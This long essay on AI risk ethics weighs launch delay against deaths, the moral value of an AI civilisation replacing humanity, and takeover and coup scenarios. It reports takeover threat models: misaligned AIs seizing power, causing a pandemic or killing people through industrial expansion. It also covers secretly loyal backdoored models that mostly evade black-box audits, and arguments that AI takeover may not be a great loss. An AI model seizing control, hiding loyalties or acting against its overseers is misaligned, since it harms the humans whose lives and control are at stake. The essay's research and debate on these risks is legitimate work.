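These models all need an exchange rate between lives and income. Gan (2026) avoids choosing one in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In this model, an AI company divides a growing supply of computing power among its customers, research on stronger systems and safety research. A regulator sets a ceiling on the monthly risk that people permanently lose control of AI. The regulator also sets a deadline for each advance, so that a rival does not overtake the company.

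In the example, which uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. One policy that respects both limits lowers this to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI services over five years. The 8% holds only if safety research is productive enough to satisfy both limits. Gan reports the risk and the loss but leaves readers to compare them.

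The exchange rate hardly matters for a cut that large. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, lowering the risk by 67 percentage points is worth $6.7 million to each American at $10 million a life, far more than most people could gain from five years of AI services. The exchange rate matters much more for deciding whether to accept the remaining 8% risk. With a gamma of 2 and Jones's original discount rate, that risk is too high to accept for any increase in income, but well worth accepting to halve the death rate.

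## How much safety a year of delay must buy

People who disagree about whom to count also disagree about how long to wait for a safer launch. We can compare their answers by asking each of them by how many percentage points a year of waiting must lower the risk of extinction to be worthwhile.

### The break-even rule

Take someone who counts only the living and wants them to have as many years of life as possible. In Bostrom's simple timing model, deaths during a year's wait cost each person, on average, a fraction m₀(1 − P) of a long life. Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, and P is the risk of the launch, which would have killed some of those people anyway. The year itself makes up for a little of this. It is worth 1/1,400 of a long life, which is m₁. Waiting therefore pays while the risk falls each year by more than:

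m₀(1 − P) − m₁

The rule follows from setting the derivative of Bostrom's formula for expected remaining years to zero, though he doesn't state it this way. With the 2.5% death rate he uses and a launch risk of 20%, the threshold is 2% minus 0.07%, or about 1.9 points a year. Safety work that removes a tenth of the risk each year lowers it by about 2 points in the first year, which is just above the threshold, so the best delay in this case was only 0.7 years.

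### Which death rate to use

The model's annual death rate of 2.5% looks too high. In a population of 8.2 billion, it would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year of waiting. Bostrom's own paper implies 62 million deaths a year, or 0.76%.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), Carlsmith uses an annual death rate of 0.75% and calls Bostrom's figure "importantly" too high, though he admits he has not fully traced the difference. The gap seems to arise because Bostrom starts from an average of 40 remaining years and assumes the same chance of death in each of them. Most people alive today are fairly young, and most of their deaths will come decades from now. A constant 2.5% matches the average remaining lifespan but moves many of those deaths into the next few years, the years that matter when choosing a launch date.

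A constant 0.76% has the opposite fault. It gets next year's deaths right but implies that people will live another 132 years on average. The death rate of people alive now will climb as they age. A rate that starts at 0.76% and rises by 3.8% a year gives both the right number of deaths now and an average of 40 remaining years.

The table gives delays in years under all three assumptions, for safety work that removes 10% of the risk each year. The first column of delays uses Bostrom's rate, and the other two are a rough recalculation that is not in his paper.

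| Initial risk | Constant 2.5% | Constant 0.76% | 0.76%, rising with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | now | now | now |
| 10% | now | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 11.3 | 8.3 |
| 50% | 9.4 | 20.0 | 14.8 |
| 80% | 13.8 | 24.5 | 18.2 |

The constant 0.76% death rate gives upper figures because it ignores ageing. Even so, at an initial risk of 20%, it raises the best delay for the living from about eight months to about eight years and lowers the break-even threshold from 1.9 points a year to about 0.5.

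In Bostrom's model, a successful launch gives everyone the same 1,400 years, so an 80-year-old who dies the week before loses as much as a child would. That is why we can count all deaths equally, even though many of those 62 million people are old. Someone who thinks the old have less to lose should set the threshold lower still.

Two of Bostrom's conclusions hold up better than the delays do. One is the case for a short pause once the real system exists. In the earlier example, where a fifteen-month pause cuts the risk from 20% to 11%, the living should still launch when progress slows. But the decision is now close, because the risk at which they should stop waiting drops from 32% to about 12%.

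Impatience can also favour speed. With a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good after the launch, a year of delay must cut a 20% risk by about 1.5 percentage points to be worthwhile if we use the actual death rate, or by 2.9 if we use Bostrom's. Most of the 1.5 points comes from postponing the better life, and correcting the death rate doesn't reduce that part.

### Adding a weight for future people

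Suppose humanity's future after the present generation is worth W times as much as a successful launch is worth to everyone now alive. A failed launch would destroy both. A year's delay hurts only the living, as long as nothing else kills humanity in the meantime. The threshold is then:

[m₀(1 − P) − m₁] / (1 + W)

With a W of 1, the future counts as much as the living do, so half as much safety is enough to justify a year of delay. The formula is exact for the first year, but over a long wait the threshold falls further because fewer of today's people are still alive to benefit.

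A W of 1 already gives the future a lot of weight, because in Bostrom's model the living stand to gain about 11 trillion years of life, roughly as much as 150 billion lives of 75 years. Longtermists would give the future much more weight, because a population of ten billion that lasted a billion years on Earth would live nearly a million times as many years in total, even without settling other star systems.

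At such weights the threshold is almost zero, as in Bostrom's argument for a delay of 10 million years, unless another catastrophe might come first. If other dangers carry a yearly extinction risk b that a successful launch would end, the threshold rises by b(1 − P), whatever the value of W. Carlsmith sets b at 0.1%, or about 10% a century, rounding up from Ord's estimate of roughly 6% a century for dangers other than AI.

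The table shows how many percentage points the launch risk must fall each year to justify waiting, assuming that the risk is now 20% and that 0.76% of people die each year.

| Weight on the future (W) | No other extinction risk | Other dangers at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 1 million | less than 0.000001 | 0.08 |

The bottom right figure comes from a model that Binder published in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, the model weighs the accumulating risk of living in a dangerous world against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard rate. With a background risk of 0.1% and safety work that removes a tenth of the launch risk each year, the best time is when the launch risk is about 0.9%.

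Binder's rule assumes only that reaching a safe future matters far more than anything that happens on the way, so it doesn't require counting future people. It also shows how a government might accept too much risk. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a war, and cared mainly about that, would launch AI at a risk of 8.7%. That is close to the risk that someone who counts only the living would accept, and about nine times the level that is best for humanity's long-run survival.

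### What people say a year is worth

In one forum exchange, several people who work on or write about AI risk tried to say how much existential risk they would accept to have powerful AI a year sooner. One of them, mostly a longtermist, would accept 0.002 points if the only harm from waiting were deaths from ordinary causes. Under the break-even rule, that corresponds to a W of roughly 350. After allowing for wars, pandemics and other shocks, this person would accept 0.1 points, mainly because a shock might leave AI in the hands of a worse government.

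Another participant thought 0.1 points was far too high, because no government would knowingly take a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction to get AI a year early. They thought society would endorse a figure nearer 0.01 points. The longtermist replied that governments seem to run large nuclear risks that they could reduce at some cost. People may also treat adding 0.1 points of risk to gain a year very differently from giving up a year to remove 0.1 points, though the trade is the same.

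A third participant, who favours faster AI, thought the common-sense figure was nearer 1 point, arguing that people spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction, run up public debt and have fewer children. The longtermist replied that people spend little on curing ageing either, but conceded part of the point, since much ordinary medical research helps the old.

Spending seems poor evidence for either side, because hardly any voters have faced this choice and protection from extinction is a public good that individuals have little reason to buy. Also, 1 point is more than the share of people who die in a year, so deaths alone can't justify requiring that much safety from a year of delay, even for someone who gives future people no weight. Justifying it also takes impatience or the hope of a much better life.

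In a separate exchange, someone objected that anyone who accepts a 1% risk of extinction for each year gained will probably destroy humanity within a century. (Taking a 1% risk a hundred times leaves a 37% chance of survival.) The reply was that nobody has to repeat the gamble, because once a safe superintelligence exists, there is no further year of AI progress to gain. That seems right, although it assumes that no later technology offers a similar trade-off.

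### What a year of delay actually buys

The other half of the comparison is how fast the risk would fall. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year, depending on how much weight future people get. He thinks that would be easy to achieve for some years, but perhaps not for decades, because the easiest safety research gets done first.

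The same reasoning leads him to criticise some supporters of a pause, who want one even if the risk is 1% or lower, or want it to last until somebody has something like a proof of safety. At the actual death rate, people alive today should wait at most about a year and a half to eliminate a 1% risk, and a longtermist who accepts the 0.1% background risk should wait about ten years.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted AI capabilities to grow slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports that he argued even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In his November essay, he writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

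His proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days for new models would cause less than a year of delay. Gould and Bostock simulated a 60-day wait in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later. A 14-day wait, the length Anthropic is trying, would delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

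About 21 million people die in 126 days. If the launch risk is 20%, waiting that long is worthwhile for the living as long as it lowers the risk by at least about 0.18 percentage points, less than a hundredth of the original risk. The proposal therefore needs only a small reduction in risk to be justified on any of these views, and someone who rejects it on behalf of the living has to believe that four months of extra safety work would achieve almost nothing.

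Lifland complains that it achieves too little. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI systems helping the safety researchers, and that the American lead over China is much too short to allow that. The AI Futures Project recommends, rather than predicts, the scenario in *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

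The choice of death rate matters most for a ten-year delay. If the risk of extinction starts at 20%, then at Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5%, the delay could not benefit the living even if it removed the risk completely, because more than a fifth of them would die first. At the rate that starts at 0.76% and rises with age, about 9% would die, and the delay benefits the living if it lowers the risk to below about 13%. If the risk starts at 50%, a fall to 46% is enough at this lower rate. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks AI systems are more likely than not to escape human control if the current race continues. For someone who shares his view and equates loss of control with extinction, a ten-year delay would need to reduce the risk only slightly to benefit the living at the lower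 death rate.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) comes closest to estimating how much extra time reduces risk. Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% in a world with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and at 75% in a world where almost nobody makes an effort. The difference is 68 percentage points, or 6.8 for each of the ten years. But the first world also has far more money, talent and political will, so time explains only part of the difference. If it explained a tenth, each year would reduce the risk by about 0.7 points, which is roughly the largest reduction that could be needed to justify a year of delay if only deaths counted. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and takeover need not mean that everybody dies.

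#### Uneven progress

A yearly rule can mislead if safety improves in jumps. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to use a pause to make people more intelligent, so that smarter researchers can solve the problem. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it depends on changing biological brains. The first years of such a pause might not reduce the risk, in which case anyone who applied the rule after one year would launch. But if the risk then fell from 50% to 10% in the tenth year, waiting would raise living people's chance of reaching a good future from 50% to about 82%.

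#### Who else waits

A year of delay also reduces risk more if rivals wait too. In an example of Carlsmith's, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Waiting therefore raises the risk by 10 points if the rival rushes, but lowers it by 40 if the rival also waits. Carlsmith points out that such a race need not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, although people often call it one. If the rival is going to wait, few prizes would justify the extra 40 points of risk from rushing. But it is hard to be confident that the rival will wait, and Carlsmith warns that a country that assumes its rival will rush may cause it to do so.

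### Which disagreements are moral

If launch risk is 20% and other dangers are 0.1% a year, a year of delay must cut launch risk by at least 0.08 percentage points to be worthwhile for a longtermist, and by 0.61 for someone who counts only the living. Whom to count changes the decision only if the reduction falls between those figures. If it is larger, both should wait, and if it is smaller, both should launch. Impatience and high hopes for life after AI extend the range to about 1.5 points, and those are partly moral matters too.

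Estimates of how much a year of delay reduces the risk vary much more widely. In the first forum exchange, the longtermist thought that a well-timed five-year slowdown could halve the risk. Starting from 20%, that is 2 percentage points a year, enough to meet nearly everyone's requirement. The participant who favours faster AI expected delay to reduce the risk by only a tiny amount, and suspected that this factual difference was the main source of their disagreement. Amodei and Lifland likewise differ over how many years it takes to make AI safe and whether a pause is feasible. Neither argument depends on excluding anyone from moral consideration.

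Some of the moral dispute is about the highest acceptable risk, rather than how much safety each year of delay must add. The same longtermist guessed that common sense would rule out a launch, however long people had waited, if expected deaths stayed above a threshold somewhere between 5% and 20% of the population. The break-even rule allows a launch at far higher risks once safety stops improving.

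The moral differences also matter more later. A participant in the second exchange thought that delaying vastly superhuman AI by about ten years probably made sense even if each year had to cut the risk by 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, but saw only about a 7% chance that the world would do as much as that standard justifies. As the risk falls, however, each further year removes less of it. If the risk starts at 20% and each year removes a tenth of what remains, both views favor waiting for about eight years. Someone who counts only the living would then launch, at a risk of 8% or 9%, while a longtermist would wait two more decades, until the risk was below 1%.

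## Whether a civilisation of AIs that replaced humanity would be a loss

Longtermists accept long delays because they treat a failed launch as the loss of everything that could have come afterwards. But Barnett points out that AI systems that killed humanity might settle space themselves. If their civilisation were about as valuable as one led by people, a takeover that killed everyone would be a disaster for 8 billion people but would make little difference to the value of the far future.

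### Barnett's argument

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett uses "unaligned" to describe AI systems that do not share human preferences. Utilitarians think people should do whatever produces the most total welfare, and they count welfare equally whoever has it. Barnett argues that a utilitarian who calls an AI takeover an astronomical loss must therefore expect AIs to produce much less welfare than humanity's descendants would. Barnett thinks people usually assume AIs would produce less without much evidence.

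The argument works only if AIs can have welfare. Barnett doubts that consciousness is rare, because octopuses and humans both seem to have it, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived over 530 million years ago. He adds that most theories explain consciousness by how a system processes information, and that AIs could process information as animals do. Under preference utilitarianism, which counts satisfied preferences, AIs might matter even if they aren't conscious.

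The AIs would also have to fare well, and Barnett argues that they could even if their goals were odd. A person can get real satisfaction from owning a luxury wristwatch, and an AI might get it from making paperclips. He also expects AIs to pick up human moral concepts, because developers train them largely on human data. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he is happy to give unaligned AIs a place in the legal system and some control of the future, just as he would be happy to give these to human children who didn't share his exact values.

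He also doesn't think human aims are a good guide to total welfare. Few people are utilitarians, and most would rather preserve wild land than cover it with data centres full of happy minds. When people create other conscious beings, it is mostly to use them, as with animals raised for meat. If alignment made a small human population very rich, a far larger population of poorer AIs might still have more total welfare.

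Barnett still regards human extinction as terrible, mainly because everyone alive would die. But he thinks it would not be far worse than the same people dying of old age over several decades. He thinks people who disagree usually care about the human species over and above the individuals in it, a view he calls "human species preservationism" and rejects as discrimination based on species. His explanation leaves out people who value particular things humanity has started, such as science or music, and would welcome successors of any species who carried them on.

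### Which civilisation would create more good lives

One commenter on Barnett's post objected that beings who set out to create excellent lives could produce far more welfare from the same computing power than an economy produces as a side effect. On this view, the comparison between human and AI civilisations depends mainly on how much each would devote to creating such lives, and a small share of a civilisation's resources might produce more welfare than all the rest.

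Another commenter offered a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, human civilisation gives equal weight to a thousand of them, and yours is one of the thousand. A human-led future gives your values a weight of one in a thousand. If the AIs' values are a random selection from the million, the expected weight of your values is one in a million.

The thousandfold gap comes from assuming that the AIs' values are random, which training on human data makes unlikely. If AIs took half their values from people, the expected weight of your values would be about one in two thousand, half of what it would be in the human-led future. The model gives a good reason to expect less from unaligned AIs, but it hardly helps to estimate how much less. Barnett replied that human generations change their values too, and that utilitarianism did not really exist 500 years ago. The commenter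 would also worry about that, but less, because future people will have much more in common with us than unaligned AIs will.

The comparison also depends on how well people would use the future. Forethought expects human-led futures to differ greatly in value. If people would achieve only 10% of the value possible, as MacAskill roughly estimates, an AI civilisation that achieved 5% would be half as good as the human one.

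Doubts about whether machines can be conscious may not be a strong reason to prefer a future led by humans to one led by AIs. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital even if humanity keeps control, so the doubts apply to both futures. They favour the human-led future mainly if people would find out which machines are conscious before filling the universe with them.

### Hendrycks's warning about utilitarians

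Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, agrees that utilitarianism could favour replacing people with AIs, and concludes that utilitarians in the AI industry are a danger to humanity. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he imagines AIs that get far more pleasure from each unit of electricity than people can. Philosophers call such beings "utility monsters", and a utilitarian would have reason to give them everything and leave people with nothing.

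The essay describes a compromise that Shulman and Bostrom once discussed, in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. Hendrycks takes this as a sign that utilitarians would choose the digital minds if they couldn't have both. He also notes that Bostrom's former institute sometimes distinguished risks to all intelligent life from Earth, AIs included, from risks to humans alone. Humans could die out while intelligent life continues. Forethought describes the opposite case, in which AI conserves humans as people have conserved giant pandas but makes the future nearly worthless.

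Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of the utilitarian-leaning staff he discusses would endorse human extinction, but he worries about what they would do if they had to choose. If voters decided to keep people in control of everything, an employee who thought this would prevent vast numbers of happy AIs from existing might release a system able to take over, despite some risk that it would kill everyone. Hendrycks calls the influence of utilitarianism a severe "insider threat" and suggests that the US government could block it once AI can do most AI research.

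His evidence that many people think this way is thin. He cites estimates by one researcher, Andrew Critch, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AIs would be morally superior, and about 5% because AIs would be fitter to survive. The essay also lists senior staff with links to effective altruism, but such links don't show that anyone would sacrifice humanity. Barnett's experience suggests the opposite, since he complains that effective altruists tend to dismiss the idea that unaligned AIs could be as valuable as people.

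In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the essay, one participant found the movement almost obsessively concerned about human extinction. They pointed out that a utilitarian can still want people to stay in control, because AIs might feel nothing, suffer, or fail to build a flourishing future. They were most annoyed that Hendrycks treats an unwelcome conclusion as proof that impartiality is wrong, since impartiality would also have required slave owners to give up their slaves, which the owners would not have welcomed.

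A moral theory's unwelcome conclusions can be evidence against it, but that evidence is weak when the people judging them have something to lose. Slaveholders did when they judged abolition, and people do when they decide whether AIs should share the world's resources. Still, agreeing to die so that someone happier can exist is very different from giving up slaves.

Non-utilitarians' principles could also lead this way. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) criticise three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI. They argue that all three endorse principles that invite readers to give human interests a radically lower priority, but play this down and suggest fairly conservative policies.

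### Eigenism and its critics

Hendrycks proposes a different moral theory, in which people should care more about those with whom they have more in common. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, multiplies each being's wellbeing, w, by its connectedness, c, to whoever is judging, and adds up the results:

value = Σ c × w

An egoist sets c at 1 for themselves and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it at 1 for everyone. Hendrycks wants something in between. He treats a person's identity as a collection of pieces of information, such as memories and values. Anyone who carries a piece gets credit for it, and people who carry the same piece split the credit. A couple's years of private history therefore connect them closely, while speaking English hardly connects them at all, because so many other people speak it.

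A community can judge outcomes in the same way. Suppose a billion people have a welfare of 80 each, and a tenth of what defines their community is generic knowledge that any AI would share. Their connectedness adds up to 1, so the outcome has a value of 80. Now add 100 trillion AIs with a welfare of 1 each. Nearly all the connectedness from the generic tenth goes to the AIs, and the value falls to about 72. On the total view, adding them would make the outcome more than a thousand times better. New AIs can come to matter to the community by building a shared history with people, and Hendrycks would restrict their autonomy until they had done so.

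Splitting a fixed amount of credit causes serious problems. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, points out that if everyone were miserable, adding slightly less miserable people would count as an improvement, much as it does on the average view. If someone were being tortured, creating a million tortured copies of them would hardly be bad, because the copies would split the credit. The theory doesn't even rule out replacement, since it might imply no loss in killing everyone on Earth if exact copies of them lived elsewhere.

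Similarity also seems the wrong thing to care about. Bentham's Bulldog objects that Eigenism would give people more reason to help a stranger who shared their favourite colour. Hendrycks's illustrative figures imply that a person should count their own wellbeing about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger's. A participant in the *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* discussion noticed that the family dog gets about 75% as much weight as all strangers from different cultures combined.

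Hendrycks could reach most of his conclusions with a simpler kind of partiality. He asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels intense bliss. Most people would say no, because a mayor's job is to serve the city. A government can have a similar duty to its citizens without measuring how much information they share.

### Impartial reasons for caution

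People with an impartial ethics can still oppose an AI takeover, partly because the AIs might do nothing worthwhile with the universe. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that a conscious AI could deserve good treatment and still have worthless goals. He thinks people who would be happy with any AI successor are comparing AIs to children, when AIs might just as well resemble companies, such as an automated PepsiCo that spreads through space maximising its profits. He also worries that developers will be able to build AIs that seem so sympathetic that anyone who doubts them looks like a monster.

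In the forum discussion of Hendrycks's essay, one participant argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals, so even someone who wanted AIs to flourish should want to solve alignment first. Another replied that such an AI might pursue its own wellbeing very effectively and also kill everyone.

Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs could be good successors to humanity if they resembled an alien civilisation that had evolved much as ours did. He calls an AI a good successor if giving it control would be better than a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. People who would want such aliens to make way for humanity might owe them the same. In 2018 he guessed that unaligned AIs pursuing their own goals would recover about 25% of the value that people lose by failing to align them. He was very unsure of this figure and could imagine changing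 it to 0% or to more than 90%.

#### A careful handover

Even people who expect AIs to be good successors have a reason to keep control for now. They can hand over later to AIs they have studied, but they probably can't regain control from AIs that turn out badly. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, but only under demanding conditions. Hendrycks cites the proposal as a sign of what utilitarians want. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. The AIs should also have stable preferences but be willing to change their values for good reasons, and should have proved themselves in lower-stakes work, such as running a company.

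Barnett objects that keeping the choice open is not neutral, because while people wait, those now alive grow old and die, and a new generation with its own values inherits the decision. The option is also worth little if the people in charge would never use it. Bentham's Bulldog expects most people to ignore moral advice they don't like, and is somewhat wary of attempts to prevent a handover in the near future, because such attempts might prevent it for good. Impartial longtermists therefore have a strong reason to want a careful handover, and a much weaker one to want people to stay in charge forever.

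#### The wrong done to people

A takeover would also wrong the people it killed or displaced, whatever the AIs went on to build. Just as nobody may murder a family so that a happier family can have their house, an employee may not release a dangerous AI for the sake of happier successors. People can accept this rule and still rank outcomes impartially. The rule helps less with deciding when to launch an AI that carries a small risk of disaster, because a ban on imposing any risk of death would also forbid driving, and the developers aren't trying to kill anyone.

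In another exchange, someone defended preferring human successors by comparing humanity to a couple who would rather have a baby than a robot. The robot they never build loses nothing, so their choice isn't unfair to it. This is a good answer to the charge of speciesism, but its strength depends on how much people want humanity to continue. Barnett doubts that people care much more about humanity's survival than about their own, since they save so little for distant generations.

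### Alignment work and delay

The break-even rule for a year's delay assumed that a failed launch destroys the whole future. Suppose instead that it leaves an AI civilisation worth a fraction v of a human-led one. If the launch risk is P, and other dangers carry a yearly risk b of leaving no civilisation at all, a longtermist who gives the future enormous weight should wait while the launch risk falls each year by more than:

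b × [1 − P(1 − v)] / (1 − v)

The table uses the earlier figures of 20% for P and 0.1% for b. A negative value means the AI civilisation would be worse than an empty universe, for example because it contained more misery than happiness.

| Value of the AI civilisation compared with a human-led one | Fall in launch risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| −50% | 0.05 points |
| 0% | 0.08 points |
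| 25% | 0.11 points |
| 50% | 0.18 points |
| 90% | 0.98 points |
| 100% | no fall is enough |

At Christiano's guess of 25%, the longtermist case for delay is almost as strong as if the AI civilisation were worthless. Someone who counts only the living needs a fall of about 0.61 points to justify delay. Longtermists need a smaller fall unless the AI civilisation would be worth more than about 84% as much as a human-led one. Above that level, they should be less willing to delay than people who count only the living, because a plague could still leave the universe empty and an AI takeover would not.

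Barnett's argument therefore requires unaligned AIs to be nearly as good as people on average. He defends this by arguing that an AI civilisation could as easily turn out far better than a human one as far worse. But people who stay in control could choose to create the better kind of AI civilisation, and an unaligned AI that had taken over would probably not give them that choice. Having the choice makes the human-led future more valuable on average, unless people would almost never choose well.

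Alignment work loses long-run value in proportion to how much an AI civilisation would be worth. If it would be worth 25% as much as a human-led one, preventing a takeover has three-quarters of the long-run value it would have if the AI civilisation were worth nothing. At 100%, preventing a takeover benefits only the people alive at the time, and above 100% it makes the far future worse. One commenter on Barnett's post cited the possibility that misaligned AI isn't clearly bad as one reason for moving from AI safety to animal welfare.

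The value of a later AI civilisation makes no difference to people who give moral weight only to those alive now. Barnett thinks they should clearly support alignment work but probably oppose delaying AI if the risk of extinction is below about one in three. That cut-off is doubtful, because even when the risk is 20%, a one-year delay benefits people alive now if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. People who value the human species for its own sake should support both alignment work and delay, and Barnett says they could accept a century without a cure for ageing to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

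If AIs can be harmed, making them safe may involve mistreating them. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if developers create AI systems that merit moral consideration, they will find it extremely hard to avoid both creating unaligned AI and mistreating AI. To protect people, for example, developers might confine a system and rewrite its goals, and either could wrong a being with interests of its own. The possibility that AIs matter morally can therefore also be a reason to delay building them, at least until people know how to make them safe without mistreating them.

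## How the views rank extinction, AI takeover and rule by a small group

An AI takeover might leave many people alive, and AI that obeys its owners perfectly might serve only a handful of people. Someone deciding which disaster to prevent first therefore has at least four to compare:

- Extinction with nothing after it, as when someone uses AI to make a plague before AI systems can keep the power stations running.
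- An AI takeover in which humans die and the AIs build their own civilisation.
- An AI takeover in which many humans live on without any power.
- Lasting rule by a small group through AI systems that obey it.

The table ranks them from 1 (least bad) to 4 (worst), with an equals sign for ties.

| View | Extinction, nothing after | Takeover, humans die | Takeover, many live on | Rule by a small group | Guess that could change the order |
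|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | 3= | 3= | 2 | 1 | Whether rulers would share wealth and medicine |
| Total | 4 | 2= | 2= | 1 | Whether rulers would create more good lives than AIs would |
| Quality of the future | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Whether rulers would ever question their own values |
| Suffering-focused | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Whether cruelty or indifference causes more suffering |

If only people alive today matter, extinction is as bad as an AI takeover that kills everyone. A takeover with survivors is better if their lives are worth living. Rule by a small group ranks best because very rich rulers could cure ageing for everyone at little cost to themselves. But it could rank worst if they kept the cure for themselves and ran the world as a prison.

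On the total view, an empty universe is the worst outcome as long as the other futures contain more happiness than misery. An AI takeover with human survivors ranks almost level with one without them, because a few billion people would be a tiny part of a civilisation that filled galaxies. The takeover with survivors might still rank higher, because AIs that spared people might also treat other minds better. Rule by a small group of humans ranks first only if they would create more good lives than the AIs, which is a guess.

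On the quality-of-the-future view, which follows MacAskill's essays, an empty universe has zero value, and AIs that killed everyone might create a little. The view doesn't have to add up welfare, so surviving human cultures can count for more than the number of people in them would justify. Rule by a small group ranks first by a narrow margin. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that even benevolent rulers would leave the world with less justice and less variety, and might make their moral mistakes permanent, as the Romans or Victorians could have done with theirs.

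A strict suffering-focused view ranks extinction as the best of the three outcomes because nobody would be left to suffer. AI takeover comes second. AIs that had killed everyone might still create suffering as a by-product of their work, and AIs that kept people alive might keep them in misery or leave them exposed to threats from a hostile rival. Rule by a small group comes last because some people enjoy cruelty or want revenge, but it would rank above AI takeover if indifferent AIs created suffering workers on a scale no tyrant would want. Someone with a milder view would rank extinction last if they gave suffering extra weight but still expected happiness to outweigh it.

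### How many people a takeover would kill

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half the people alive would die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction would be 25%.

Much of the danger comes from industrial growth. AIs that expanded as fast as possible might boil the oceans or break up the biosphere for materials, killing people as a side effect. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. So AIs that cared even very slightly about people might keep them alive.

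Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that AIs would have at least that much motive, either from their own preferences or because someone else, such as aliens they met later, would reward them. He sees a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, perhaps because AIs in an industrial race could not accept any delay. That leaves about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After adjusting for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity at 25%.

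The takeover itself could also be deadly. A relatively weak AI might need to cause a pandemic to take over, and caring slightly about people would not stop it from doing so. If industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of humanity on average. He sees a smaller chance, about 8%, that many people will die because AIs actively want to kill them or change them beyond recognition.

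One reader of the notes accepted much of this reasoning but put the chance that AIs would care even a little about people at no more than 10% to 15%. The reader argued that developers who had instilled real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover as well. On that estimate, slight concern would save people in only about one takeover in ten. Neither estimate rests on much evidence, and Greenblatt calls his own notes low-effort and very speculative.

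He also thinks such disagreements should change few decisions. On the total view, this is because the AIs control the future either way. It can also hold for someone who counts only people alive today. Suppose half of humanity survives a takeover and lives another 40 ordinary years. In Bostrom's model, a successful launch would have given everybody 1,400 years, so people lose 98.6% of the years they could have had, compared with 100% if the takeover killed everyone.

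Deaths matter much more if the AIs would also cure ageing for the survivors. A 20% risk of takeover would then be about as bad for people alive today as a 10% risk of extinction. If safety work removed a tenth of the risk each year, the best delay for them would be about 3.5 years instead of 8.3, assuming a death rate that rises with age.

### How a small group could take power

Dictators need soldiers to fire on crowds and officials to carry out orders, and these people sometimes refuse. Replacing them with AI removes this informal check on rulers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize power without their cooperation.

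The simplest route to rule by a small group is a military whose AI systems obey the head of government instead of the law. Another is a secret loyalty. A senior employee at an AI company might train a model to serve them while it appears to work normally. If the company used that model to help build later ones, those models could inherit the loyalty, and an army could eventually buy one. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* suggests that such loyalties may be hard to find from outside. Its 2026 tests mostly failed to detect them in deliberately altered models, though checks on the training data worked much better.

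A small group may not need a coup to take power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labour, people lose influence over the institutions that used to depend on them. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, and a general strike achieves nothing if machines do all the work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a scenario in which a country still holds elections and its people are getting richer, but a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes.

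According to *PowerBench* (2026), which measures how much models help users who want to shift power, Anthropic prohibits assistance with illegitimate concentration of power, and OpenAI prohibits the erosion of civic participation. These rules probably protect better against customers than against company leaders, who could retrain the models.

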